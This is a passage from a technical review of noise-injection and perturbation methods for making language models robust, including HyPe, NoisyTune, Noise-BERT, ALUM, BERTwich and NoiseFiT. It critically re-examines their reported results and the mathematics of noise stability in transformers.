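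The MNLI-trained models got worse on SICK, by 0.5 points with HyPe-N and 1.1 with HyPe-U. SICK's development set has only 495 examples, so these losses amount to about three and six examples. The gains on SICK after training on SNLI amount to about seven and thirteen examples, which is only slightly better evidence. MNLI draws on many kinds of text, which may be why HyPe-U added so little to models trained on it.

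The researchers also repeated R3F's probing test, which starts from RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2. They used four other tasks and trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's states. The upper layers' states were more useful after HyPe than after plain fine-tuning, which points to less representational collapse. The lower layers hardly differed. HyPe also made the hidden states of a text's tokens less similar to one another near the top of the model, as measured by their average cosine similarity. The paper shows both results only as curves, and in both comparisons the plain model had dropout and the HyPe model did not.

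### AdvGLUE

HyPe is one of the few methods of this kind whose developers tested it on deliberately altered text. They report that it raised BERT-large's accuracy from 40.46% to 48.56% on AdvGLUE's version of RTE and from 33.03% to 34.45% on its version of SST-2.

AdvGLUE has a full test set and a smaller public development set. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists 304 RTE questions and 1,420 SST-2 questions in the test set. The development set, according to Hugging Face's *Adversarial GLUE* page, has 81 RTE questions and 148 SST-2 questions. Yuan and colleagues don't state which set they used, but their scores can help identify it, because each score must correspond to a whole number of correct answers.

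HyPe's RTE score equals 118 correct answers out of 243, the total for three runs on the 81 public questions. Its scores on the other tasks also fit three runs on the public set, to within 0.01 points. None of the plain scores fit three runs on the public set, but they do fit a single run on the full test set: 123 of 304 on RTE, 469 of 1,420 on SST-2, 385 of 968 on QNLI and 160 of 422 on QQP. So the HyPe and plain scores probably come from different sets of questions, although the paper describes all of them as averages over three seeds.

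*Robust Fine-tuning via Perturbation and Interpolation from In-batch Instances* (Tong, Dong and colleagues, 2022) provides a plain baseline on the public set. Its main experiments also use BERT-large.

| Task | Public questions | Plain, Yuan and colleagues | HyPe | Plain, Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 81 | 40.46 | 48.56 | 41.73 |
| SST-2 | 148 | 33.03 | 34.45 | 47.57 |
| QNLI | 148 | 39.77 | 47.97 | 46.40 |
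| QQP | 78 | 37.91 | 40.17 | 38.45 |
| MNLI, matched | 121 | 28.72 | 32.51 | 34.99 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 162 | 27.05 | 27.78 | 30.00 |

HyPe scores an average of 4.1 points higher than the baseline in the paper over the six rows, but 1.3 points lower than the baseline from Tong and colleagues. The two groups may have trained their models differently, so the lower score doesn't mean that HyPe makes a model more fragile, but the published gains are not good evidence that it improves robustness.

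Even if both RTE scores came from the same 81 questions, the gain would be fewer than seven questions. The choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 5.5 points, however many seeds are run. HyPe also scores below 50%, worse than guessing, on RTE, SST-2, QNLI and QQP, which have two labels each. Such scores are normal on AdvGLUE, which includes automatically altered texts only if they fooled several BERT and RoBERTa models, but a user would not call a model with these scores robust.

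### Noise in the weights

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyTune*, add noise to a model's weights once, before fine-tuning begins. They argue that a pre-trained model may have overfitted its pre-training data, and that a little noise makes it easier to adapt. For each weight matrix $W$, the noisy version is

$$\tilde W=W+U\!\left(-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)\cdot\text{std}(W),$$

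where $U$ draws uniform noise and $\text{std}(W)$ is the standard deviation of the matrix's entries. Matrices with more widely spread entries get more noise.

Deußer, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Randomness Improves the Performance of Transformer Models*, asked which parts of a model should get this noise. They tested this on two tasks that GLUE does not cover. In the first, a BERT-based model finds financial figures in company reports and links each to what it measures, such as net revenue. In the second, a model with an encoder and a decoder (the part that writes the output) summarises US bills. They scored the summaries by averaging four ROUGE measures.

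| Parameters with noise | Extraction, F1 | Summarisation, ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.70 | 34.15 |
| All | 42.82 | 35.13 |
| Biases only | 43.67 | 34.85 |
| Weights without biases | 43.08 | 34.70 |
| Residual connections and layer normalisation | 43.41 | – |
| Two zones of layers, with different noise | 42.20 | – |
| Encoder only | – | 34.71 |
| Decoder only | – | 35.53 |

Every noisy version beat plain fine-tuning, but noise worked best in the biases for extraction and in the decoder for summarisation. Deußer and colleagues conclude that the location is one more setting to tune. The best amount of noise also varied, with $\lambda$ ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. At $\lambda=0.81$, the typical noise is about 23% of the standard deviation of the weights, a far larger disturbance than HyPe's.

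Each score is an average over five seeds, but the paper doesn't report the spread. The extraction test has only 240 sentences, and the researchers tuned $\lambda$ separately for each noisy version but tried only one setting for the plain model. They describe only a training set and a test set for the bills, so they may have used the test data to choose the noise. The 1.4-point ROUGE gain was measured on 3,269 bills, so it is less likely than the 3-point extraction gain to depend on a few lucky examples.

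These experiments also don't train a model to resist noise, because they add noise to the weights only once, and training then continues from the changed weights without any more noise.

Pecher and colleagues found no such benefit from noise in the weights. They added it periodically during training, and BERT-base averaged 85.4 with and without it. In preliminary runs of their own method, adding noise to the weights of all layers was hard to tune because slightly too much made the model worse than random guessing, while slightly less had almost no effect.

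They had more success using noise to create several models from one. Their method adds noise only to the newly initialised weights, trains the resulting copies for a while and averages them. After several rounds, a final set of copies votes on each answer. This raised the average score to 87.5 but took 3.7 times as many training steps. A vote among ten separately trained models scored 86.4.

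## Noise-BERT: learning to resist noise during pre-training

HyPe and most of the earlier methods add noise to the vectors inside an encoder while it learns a task. Noise-BERT mainly uses corrupted text instead, and starts training on it before fine-tuning. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2024) designed it for slot filling, in which a dialogue system labels the words that give the details of a request.

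In "i am looking for a museum to visit", for example, the model should mark "museum" as a type of attraction and every other word as outside any slot. The test requests come from RADDLE, for which crowd workers rewrote requests about hotels, restaurants, trains and attractions. Some versions contain typos ("musem") or speech-recognition errors ("chief" for "cheap"). Others paraphrase the request, shorten it or pad it.

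### Two further pre-training tasks

Zhao and colleagues start from BERT and use software to corrupt the clean training requests. It adds, deletes or replaces characters, deletes or inserts words, swaps in homophones, and replaces whole sentences with synonymous ones. The model then trains on two tasks at once:

- **Slot masked prediction** hides all the tokens of some slot values, and the model predicts them from the rest of the request.
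- **Noise discrimination** asks whether a request is clean or corrupted. A linear layer answers from the hidden state of the classification token.

The total loss weights the tasks at 0.6 and 0.4. Predicting hidden slot values should teach the model to rely on context, which helps when a typo has ruined the slot word.

Noise discrimination is an odd choice for a method meant to resist noise, because it trains the model to encode in its hidden states whether the text is corrupted. A model whose hidden states did not react to noise would do no better than chance at this task.

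The pre-training data are the same as the fine-tuning data, so the extra stage gives the model more training on the task's requests but no new text.

### The part that acts on hidden states

Fine-tuning adds a contrastive loss, which draws the hidden representations of a clean request and its corrupted copy together. Let $q$ represent the clean request, $k^+$ its corrupted copy, and $k_i$ all the corrupted copies in the batch. The standard form of this loss is

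$$\mathcal{L}_{cl}=-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(q,k^+)/\tau)}{\sum_i\exp(\text{sim}(q,k_i)/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. If the similarity is the cosine, the usual choice, this equals

$$\frac{\|\hat q-\hat k^+\|^2}{2\tau}-\frac1\tau+\log\sum_i\exp(\text{sim}(q,k_i)/\tau),$$

with $\hat q$ and $\hat k^+$ rescaled to length 1. The first term is a consistency penalty. It resembles LNSR's squared distance, except that the disturbance comes from altered text and the model cannot reduce the distance by shrinking its hidden states.

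The last term pushes the clean request away from the corrupted copies of other requests. If the encoder represented all texts identically, LNSR's penalty would fall to zero, but the contrastive loss would still be $\log 16\approx2.77$ with 16 copies in the batch.

The other addition is adversarial training, which does perturb vectors. The program computes the gradient $g$ of the slot-filling loss and runs the model again with the perturbation

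$$v=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

It then adds the losses of both passes. Each loss compares the predictions with the correct labels, so this is not a consistency penalty. Zhao and colleagues describe the perturbation as noise added to the input, which suggests that they perturb the embeddings, but they don't define the perturbed vector clearly or give a value for $\epsilon$. The contrastive loss has a weight of 0.3 and the adversarial loss has a weight of 0.7.

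Noise-BERT is easy to confuse with NoRBERT ("Noisy Regularized BERT"), which does inject noise into a hidden layer. In *Regularizing Transformers With Deep Probabilistic Layers*, Cobo Aguilera, Martínez Olmos and colleagues (2021) trained a variational autoencoder on the hidden states of one BERT layer. The autoencoder compresses each state from 768 numbers to a random code of 150, then reconstructs an approximate copy. NoRBERT passes this copy upwards instead of the original, and only the part of BERT above it is retrained. Unusual states get more noise because the autoencoder reconstructs them less accurately. When the model was tested on filling in missing words, noise near the bottom brought its output closer to the original text, while noise at the top made its word choices more varied.

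### Results and a missing baseline

The strongest earlier method in Zhao and colleagues' comparison is *PSSAT* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which trained a text generator on Twitter posts and used it to rewrite training requests in more varied ways. Noise-BERT averages 83.95 across the five kinds of altered text, compared with 82.07 for PSSAT. More than a third of that lead comes from typos, where Noise-BERT scores 71.15 and PSSAT scores 67.65.

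Zhao and colleagues did not report results for plain BERT without noise training. In *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues from the same research group tested it on closely matching data from RADDLE. They put a small recurrent network (an LSTM) on top of BERT-large and averaged the results over three seeds.

| Model | Clean | Typos | Speech errors | Paraphrased, shortened or padded | Average of all five |
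|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSSAT, rerun by Zhao and colleagues | 95.8 | 67.7 | 83.7 | 86.3 | 82.1 |
| Noise-BERT | 96.2 | 71.2 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| BERT, no noise training | 96.2 | 67.6 | 82.8 | 87.5 | 82.6 |
| BERT, random character edits | 96.0 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 | 84.7 |
| BERT, worst-case vector perturbation | 96.4 | 68.9 | 83.8 | 87.6 | 83.1 |

Plain BERT beats the rerun of PSSAT. Noise-BERT improves on plain BERT by 1.4 points, but simply training on random character edits gives a larger improvement of 2.1 points. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues don't state which size of BERT they used and the test requests may differ slightly.

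PSSAT's published results are also better than those from the rerun. Dong and colleagues reported an average of 87.0 on the four kinds of alteration other than typos, mainly using an LSTM with fixed word vectors instead of BERT. On the same four kinds, the rerun of PSSAT averages 85.7 and Noise-BERT averages 87.2. If the published scores are right, Noise-BERT's lead outside typos shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.2.

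On SNIPS, another collection of spoken-style requests, Zhao and colleagues combined several kinds of noise. Noise-BERT scored 59.1 on requests with both typos and added irrelevant text, compared with 54.3 for PSSAT. In a similar test, Liu, Wang and colleagues reached 63.8 with an LSTM trained on character edits and worst-case perturbations.

### What the ablation measures

Zhao and colleagues removed one part of Noise-BERT at a time. The last column below is the clean score minus the average on altered text.

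| Version | Clean | Altered text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Noise-BERT | 96.16 | 83.95 | 12.2 |
| Without further pre-training | 91.37 | 78.25 | 13.1 |
| Without slot masked prediction | 92.46 | 79.22 | 13.2 |
| Without noise discrimination | 92.67 | 78.69 | 14.0 |
| Without contrastive loss | 93.16 | 79.66 | 13.5 |
| Without adversarial training | 91.52 | 78.10 | 13.4 |

The Noise-BERT paper concludes that every part of the method is necessary, but the scores on clean text cast doubt on that. Without further pre-training, the model is still BERT fine-tuned on this task, so it should score close to plain BERT's 96.2. It scores 91.37, also below the 96.04 of NAT, a simpler baseline that trains on random character edits. On altered text, it trails NAT by 2.8 points.

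So the reduced versions do worse than a model with none of Noise-BERT's parts. Perhaps the extra losses harm BERT unless the further pre-training comes first, or the reduced versions needed different settings or longer training. Either way, the drops don't show how much each part would add to plain BERT.

Most of the loss is also unrelated to noise. Without the pre-training, performance drops by 5.7 points on altered text, but it still drops by 4.8 points on clean text. The 0.9-point difference is a better estimate of what pre-training contributes to robustness.

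### Text noise and hidden noise as training signals

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of noise. With an LSTM and no BERT, random character edits raised the score on typos from 64.3 to 76.3, while worst-case perturbations of the word vectors raised it only to 67.9. The vector perturbations helped more on paraphrased, shortened and padded requests, raising the average from 85.4 to 87.6, compared with 86.4 for character edits.

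With BERT, vector perturbations lost most of that advantage, adding only 0.1 points on the reworded requests. Text noise mainly helped with the kind of error it imitated. Character edits still added more than 10 points on typos but lowered scores on reworded requests by 0.6 points.

The tokenizer explains much of this. *BERTwich* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2023) gives the example of "studebt", which BERT splits into "stud", "eb" and "t". A model can learn from misspelt text that these three tokens together can mean "student", but it can't learn this from small noise around the vector for "student".

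Text noise also has drawbacks. Someone has to guess which errors users will make, and an edit can delete the word that the model should label. Deleting or inserting words misaligns the clean and noisy hidden states, so Liu, Wang and colleagues applied consistency penalties only to other kinds of edits.

They tried three ways of using the character edits with the LSTM. Training on the correct labels of the edited text gave 76.3 on typos, penalising differences in predictions gave 73.7, and penalising differences in hidden states gave 71.9. All three beat the baseline of 64.3. The penalties were much smaller than the task loss and all had a weight of 1, so tuning the weights might narrow the gaps between the three methods.

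Corrupting the input can also work less well than adding noise inside the model. In *Adaptive noise-augmented attention for enhancing Transformer fine-tuning on longitudinal medical data*, a transformer pre-trained on patient records scored 72.2 at predicting heart failure on one dataset. Masking the input lowered the score to 70.0, while adding random noise to the embeddings raised it to 73.6. The reported spreads of 1.5 to 3.2 points are too large to rank the three methods reliably.

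### ALUM: worst-case noise during pre-training

Like SMART, ALUM perturbs embeddings, but it can do so before the model is fine-tuned for any task. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) added SMART's smoothness penalty to BERT's masked-word training. The penalty compares the model's predictions on perturbed embeddings with its predictions on clean ones. This suits pre-training because a masked word often has several acceptable replacements, so the "correct" label can be misleading.

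They pre-trained BERT-base normally for 500,000 steps, then with the penalty for another 500,000. The radius was $10^{-5}$, as in SMART, but the penalty's weight was 10 during pre-training. They dropped SMART's proximal term because starting with normal training made it largely unnecessary.

The published algorithm may not find worst-case perturbations, because it leaves out SMART's normalisation of the gradient. Unless the code normalises the gradient, the noise would stay almost random, as in the open-source reimplementation of SMART.

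As a control, Liu, Cheng and colleagues trained a BERT model normally for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long as training ALUM. They fine-tuned all three models below in the ordinary way, so any benefit had to carry over from pre-training.

| Test | BERT-base | BERT-base, longer training | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
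| MNLI, matched | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 84.4 | 84.8 | 86.1 |
| Disease names in biomedical text, F1 | 84.6 | – | 86.9 |
| ANLI, test | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| SQuAD with a distracting sentence, F1 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |

Longer training accounts for about half of the gain on SQuAD 1.1 and a smaller share on the other tasks. ALUM also improved biomedical name recognition by 1.4 and 0.8 points on two further datasets, although its pre-training text came from Wikipedia. These tests had no control model that was trained for longer, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

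The distracting sentences are better evidence of robustness than ANLI, because the same questions also exist without them. Adding them lowered F1 by 33.4 points for the longer-trained BERT and 30.4 for ALUM. The penalty made the model somewhat more robust to a change far larger than the penalty's radius, but both models still lost about a third of their score.

RoBERTa-large gained less. Another 100,000 steps of ordinary pre-training left its MNLI score almost unchanged, at 90.3, while the same number of steps with ALUM raised it to 90.9. Compared with the published RoBERTa scores, ALUM gained 0.7 points on RTE, or two questions, and lost 0.3 on STS-B.

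The reported gain of 7.3 points on ANLI is probably too high. Liu, Cheng and colleagues compare ALUM's 57.0 with a RoBERTa test score of 49.7. *InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists 53.7 for RoBERTa trained on the same datasets, which would reduce the gain to 3.3 points. It also lists 57.1 for SMART, so penalising only during fine-tuning worked equally well here. Adding SMART's fine-tuning to ALUM helped a little, raising the ANLI development score by 1.1 points.

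Pre-training BERT-base with ALUM took ten days on 16 V100 GPUs. Later work mostly applied this kind of training to models that had already finished pre-training. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) still lists adversarial pre-training as a possible way to make models more robust.

### BERTwich: new layers trained on misspelt text

Srivastava and Chiang wanted BERT to handle typos and dialects without training a model from scratch. They added randomly initialised encoder layers to BERT-base, usually one below the existing 12 layers, one above, or both. They then continued masked-word training on about a tenth of Wikipedia, changing each letter with 5% probability. The training took 2.9 days on one GPU.

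They fine-tuned on a clean copy of the task data and a second copy with up to 40% of letters altered. One test put a typo in every word of English film reviews. In another, models fine-tuned on standard German had to identify what speakers wanted when they made requests in South Tyrolean or Swiss German, with no dialect data in training. The table gives average accuracy over five fine-tuning seeds.

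| Test | Letters altered in second copy | Plain BERT | Noisy pre-training, no new layers | Noisy pre-training, new layers at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with typos | 0% | 51.5 | 56.4 | 59.7 |
| English with typos | 30% | 66.1 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| South Tyrolean | 0% | 79.9 | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| South Tyrolean | 30% | 93.5 | 92.9 | 96.3 |
| Swiss German | 0% | 59.7 | 72.4 | 73.7 |
| Swiss German | 30% | 90.1 | 86.6 | 86.1 |

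Altering letters during fine-tuning helped most, and it helped with dialects even though random misspellings imitate them only crudely. Noisy pre-training added 7.7 points on English typos, and the new layers brought no further gain. On South Tyrolean, the layers added 3.4 points, about ten of the 300 test sentences. On Swiss German, plain BERT with noisy fine-tuning did best. Srivastava and Chiang ran the continued pre-training only once per model, so the five seeds don't measure how much that stage varies.

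Noisy pre-training also lowered accuracy on clean English text, from 91.0 to 88.8 when fine-tuning used no noise. At all five noise levels, the clean-text scores for the model with layers at both ends are identical to those of another model that had no noisy pre-training, so they are probably a copying error.

Srivastava and Chiang also compared hidden states before fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between a word's final state and that of its misspelt version rose from 0.24 in plain BERT to 0.54 with noisy pre-training and 0.70 with layers at both ends. Between Swiss German sentences and their standard German versions, it rose from 0.70 in plain BERT to 0.80 in the model with both new layers.

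But plain BERT beat that model by 4 points on Swiss German after noisy fine-tuning. The similarity could have risen partly because all sentences became more alike, and the paper gives no figures for unrelated sentences to check this.

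## Noise training in generative language models

A generative model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability at each position in a text, so a consistency penalty can compare its clean and noisy predictions just as it compares an encoder's. NEFTune, one of the earlier techniques that *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) reviews, is the simplest noise method for these models. It uses no penalty and adds uniform noise to the input embeddings while a model learns to follow instructions. NoiseFiT (2025) instead adds noise to selected hidden layers to reduce false statements. A 2026 regulariser trains small models from scratch to give the same output when random tokens replace part of the input.

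### How NoiseFiT chooses layers and scales the noise

NoiseFiT is the method from *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, which came up under RAPT because it ranks layers by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). To get the ratio for each layer, the program runs the model with and without noise and computes

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\text{mean}\,|h^{\text{clean}}|}{\text{mean}\,|h^{\text{noisy}}-h^{\text{clean}}|}.$$

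It then trains with noise in only a few layers (three in most runs), either those where this ratio is highest or those where it is lowest. The ratio rose with depth in the Llama and Mistral models but fell in Gemma, so the "lowest SNR" setting adds noise near the bottom of Mistral and near the top of Gemma.

Within a chosen layer, coordinate $j$ of a hidden state gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation

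$$\sigma_j=\sigma_{\text{base}}\,\alpha\,g\cdot\text{MAD}\cdot\exp\!\Big(-\beta\,\frac{|h_j-m|}{\text{MAD}}\Big)\cdot e^{\bar H}.$$

Here $m$ is the median of the state's coordinates, MAD is their median distance from $m$, $\alpha$ is a learned factor, $g$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions. The first exponential reduces the noise on unusually large values. With $\beta=1$, a coordinate five MADs from the median gets 0.7% of the noise that one at the median gets. The second exponential adds noise where the model's predictions are uncertain. If the model splits its probability evenly between ten tokens, $e^{\bar H}=10$. With $\sigma_{\text{base}}=0.1$ and $\alpha=g=1$, coordinates near the median would then get noise as large as the MAD.

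Since $\alpha$ is learned, training could lower the loss by shrinking $\alpha$, which would switch the noise off. The paper's lemma shows that the noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance of every coordinate, although the paper calls the noise "variance-preserving".

The training loss has three parts:

$$0.5\,\ell_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,D_{KL}(p_\tau\,\|\,q_1)+0.1\,D_{KL}(q_1\,\|\,q_2).$$

The ordinary loss $\ell_{\text{clean}}$ is computed from the clean pass. The predictions from two noisy passes are $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $p_\tau$ is the clean prediction after dividing the token scores by a temperature $\tau$. At $\tau=1$, the middle term is a consistency penalty much like RAPT's. A temperature above 1 flattens the target, so the term would also discourage confident predictions, even without noise.

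The comparison model trained on the ordinary loss alone, and no run kept the extra terms while setting the noise to zero, so any improvement could come from the noise, the flattened targets or both.

Each NoiseFiT training step needs at least three forward passes. The method used 61.3% of GPU memory on average, against 35.5% for plain fine-tuning. Its developers infer a lower computational load from slightly lower GPU utilisation and power use, but these are rates, so they don't measure the total computation in a training run.

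### Fewer false statements, at some cost

The researchers fine-tuned five models on 832 short questions and answers about subjects such as capitals, inventions and the causes of diseases. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then asked the models 208 similar questions, five times each. The AI model Grok 3 wrote the dataset and graded the answers.

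The table shows the scores on those questions, where a higher score means fewer false statements. The "average" column is the mean over every noise setting in the paper (13 for Mistral and four for each of the other models). The last two columns give averages over six standard benchmarks covering exam questions, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | NoiseFiT, average | NoiseFiT, best | Benchmarks, plain | Benchmarks, same best setting |
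|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26.4 | 28.8 | 33.2 | 36.6 | 21.2 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 55.8 | 18.3 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50.6 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 54.6 | 25.5 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 77.2 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 26.2 | 26.7 |

The best setting beats plain fine-tuning in every model, but the researchers picked it using the same 208 questions on which they report its score. The average across settings is a fairer guide to the result someone would get without picking the setting that way. On average, Qwen improves clearly, Gemma and Llama-3B improve less, Llama-1B barely changes and Mistral gets worse, with only three of its 13 settings beating plain fine-tuning. Mistral's best lead of 1.2 points amounts to two or three questions. With 208 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3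 points from the choice of questions alone.

The paper's significance tests don't settle this, because they compare each noisy model with the model before any fine-tuning. A small p-value could simply mean that fine-tuning on 832 examples changed the answers.

The losses on other tasks were clearest for Gemma. The setting that gave its best score on false statements lowered its instruction-following score from 37.5 to 29.2 and its mathematics score from 4.7 to 2.2. With a tenth of the base noise in the highest-SNR layers, it still reached 53.2 on false statements, and its instruction-following score rose to 39.4. For Qwen, the best setting against false statements lowered the instruction-following score by 3 points.

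Some of the reported benchmark gains are too small to matter. For example, the share of mathematics problems that Llama-1B solved rose from 0.07% to 0.17%.

Fine-tuning also lowered performance, and adding noise only partly restored it. On questions about animals, Mistral scored 63.5 before fine-tuning, 34.1 after fine-tuning without noise and 43.6 after fine-tuning with the best noise setting.

All these tests use clean prompts, so they don't show whether NoiseFiT makes a model more tolerant of typos. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured typo tolerance directly, but put the noise in the text. It corrupted characters in some of the prompts during instruction tuning and trained the model to give the answer to the clean prompt. Accuracy on clean prompts stayed within a point of the baseline, and accuracy on corrupted prompts rose. Fine-tuning only the last four layers of an already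 trained model on pairs of clean and corrupted text improved the paper's measure of noise resistance, but task accuracy fell to nearly zero.

### A formal definition of noise stability

In LNSR, noise stability means that the hidden states of a given text move little when small noise enters below. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, use the term for an average over random inputs. Let $X$ be a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, $Z$ another such vector, and

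$$Y=\rho X+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,\qquad \text{Stab}_\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)f(Y)\big].$$

$X$ and $Y$ have the same distribution, and $\rho$ sets how similar they are. At $\rho=1$ they are identical, and the stability equals $\|f\|^2=\mathbb{E}[f(X)^2]$, the average squared output. Expanding a square connects this to the squared distance that LNSR penalises:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-f(Y))^2\big]=2\big(\|f\|^2-\text{Stab}_\rho(f)\big).$$

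A function is therefore stable if its output changes little relative to the output's size. But the input changes are large. At $\rho=0.9$, the typical distance between $X$ and $Y$ is 45% of the length of $X$, compared with 5% noise in LNSR.

High stability limits how much a function can depend on interactions among many inputs. For example, the product of $k$ different inputs, $f(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_k$, has stability $\rho^k$, because each pair $X_i, Y_i$ has correlation $\rho$ and the pairs are independent. At $\rho=0.9$, the stability is 0.9 for a single input but only about 0.35 for a product of ten.

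The same holds for any function with a finite average square. It is a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under Gaussian inputs. If $W_k$ is the part of $\|f\|^2$ that comes from polynomials of degree $k$, then

$$\text{Stab}_\rho(f)=\sum_k\rho^k\,W_k.$$

Now suppose that the stability is at least $(1-\delta)\|f\|^2$, and let $W_{\ge T}$ be the total from degree $T$ upwards. Terms below $T$ shrink by a factor of at most 1, and terms from $T$ upwards by at least $\rho^T$, so

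$$(1-\delta)\|f\|^2\le \|f\|^2-(1-\rho^T)\,W_{\ge T},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad W_{\ge T}\le\frac{\delta}{1-\rho^T}\,\|f\|^2.$$

To keep this share below $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon>\delta$, it is enough that

$$T\ge\log_{1/\rho}\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-\delta}.$$

The paper's main text inverts the fraction, but the appendix has it right. The inverted version would make the bound negative, so every $T$ would satisfy it. With $\rho=0.9$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the correct fraction is 2 and the logarithm is 6.58, so $T=7$. If a function keeps 95% of its squared size under this noise, terms of degree 7 or more make up at most 10% of its original squared size.

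Haris and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to find that terms of degree 15 or more contribute at most 2% in BERT and RoBERTa. Average sensitivity, an older measure based on changing one input at a time, gives looser limits of 4% and 19%.

Researchers wanted a measure that would explain why a few tokens dominate the output of models such as GPT-2. They measured each token's influence from derivatives with respect to the embeddings. In texts of 256 tokens, only five to ten tokens each accounted for at least 10% of the total influence, so influence was concentrated: even five such tokens carry at least half of it. The researchers contrasted this count with the 1,024 such tokens that a theorem about average sensitivity would allow, but the contrast means little because at most ten tokens can each hold 10% of the total in any model.

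However, noise stability doesn't explain it. A stable function has few high-order interactions, but it can still use every token. For example, the sum of all $n$ inputs divided by $\sqrt n$ has stability $\rho$, the same as a function that copies only one input.

### What happens in one layer, and in many

For attention, Haris and colleagues study two extreme cases with very high-dimensional random inputs. If the product of the query and key weights is the identity matrix, each token ends up attending only to itself. The layer is then linear, and its stability is proportional to $\rho$. If that product is a random matrix, each token attends to a single, arbitrarily chosen token, and noise can change which one. The stability is then proportional to $\rho\,s(\rho)$, where $s(\rho)$ is the chance that the choice stays the same. For two tokens, their formula reduces to

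$$s(\rho)=\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin(\rho^2),$$

which is 0.80 at $\rho=0.9$. With more tokens there are more rivals, and the chance falls.

For the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero in many feed-forward networks, the exact result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(X)\,\text{ReLU}(Y)]=\frac{1}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)\Big).$$

They model a deep network by using this result as the next layer's $\rho$. The values settle near 0.217, or at $2/(3\pi)\approx0.212$ in a simpler linear approximation. They call this "weak dampening" because some stability remains at any depth.

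The formula gives an average product, not a correlation. Two identical inputs have $\rho=1$ and produce identical outputs, but the formula gives 0.5 because ReLU halves the average square. Repeating the step gives 0.30 and then 0.24, even though the outputs remain identical. The limit near 0.21 therefore depends on never rescaling the activations between layers.

Doubling the formula corrects for the lost size:

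$$c(\rho)=\frac1\pi\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)\Big).$$

Now $c(1)=1$, as it should be. The slope, $1-\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, is below 1 for every smaller $\rho$, so the curve lies above the line $c=\rho$ and the similarity rises towards 1. For unrelated inputs, the similarity rises from 0 to 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 over four layers. This happens because ReLU outputs are never negative, so even unrelated inputs produce partly similar outputs.

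Layer normalisation subtracts the mean as well as rescaling, and that reverses the result again. Without the shared positive mean, the similarity becomes

$$\frac{c(\rho)-1/\pi}{1-1/\pi},$$

which is lower than $\rho$ everywhere between 0 and 1 and falls towards 0 over many layers. From $\rho=0.9$, a single layer gives 0.455 with no correction, 0.910 with rescaling and 0.867 with both steps. So the same network dampens noise, removes it or amplifies it depending on what happens between its layers. Real transformers also have residual connections, which this theory leaves out, so none of the three limits predicts what BERT or GPT-2 will do.

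The same problem appears when the paper adds attention. Its recurrence predicts that stability approaches a positive limit, but in simulations stability fell to zero when the value weights shrank the signal. This happened because the outputs were getting smaller, and halving an output quarters its stability.

Haris and colleagues also derive upper and lower bounds that need fewer assumptions, but these bounds quickly become useless. An attention layer widens them by a factor of $\exp(4d^2B^2\|W_K\|_\infty\|W_Q\|_\infty)$ in each direction, where $d$ is the dimension and $B$ is the largest input. With $d=128$, $B=1$ and both norms equal to 0.1, the factor is about $10^{284}$.

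### A regulariser that replaces tokens

For training, Haris and colleagues replace Gaussian noise with changes to the text. Each token stays with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, and otherwise a random token from the vocabulary takes its place. With $M(X)$ and $M(Y)$ for the model's output probabilities on the original and altered text, the loss becomes

$$\ell(M(X),y)-\gamma\sum_i M(X)_i\,M(Y)_i.$$

This needs one extra forward pass per step. Unlike KL divergence, the sum rewards confidence as well as agreement. Two identical predictions of (0.6, 0.4) give a sum of 0.52, while predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) give a higher sum, 0.66, even though they disagree.

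The experiments study grokking, in which a model's validation accuracy jumps long after the model has fitted its training data. One task is addition modulo 113, with 2,000 training examples and a two-layer transformer. The regulariser cut the number of iterations before the jump from about 4,500 to 3,300, or 27%. (The paper's figure of 36% is the increase in speed.) On noisy sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether two or three particular bits add up to an odd number, the paper reports a speed-up of about 35%.

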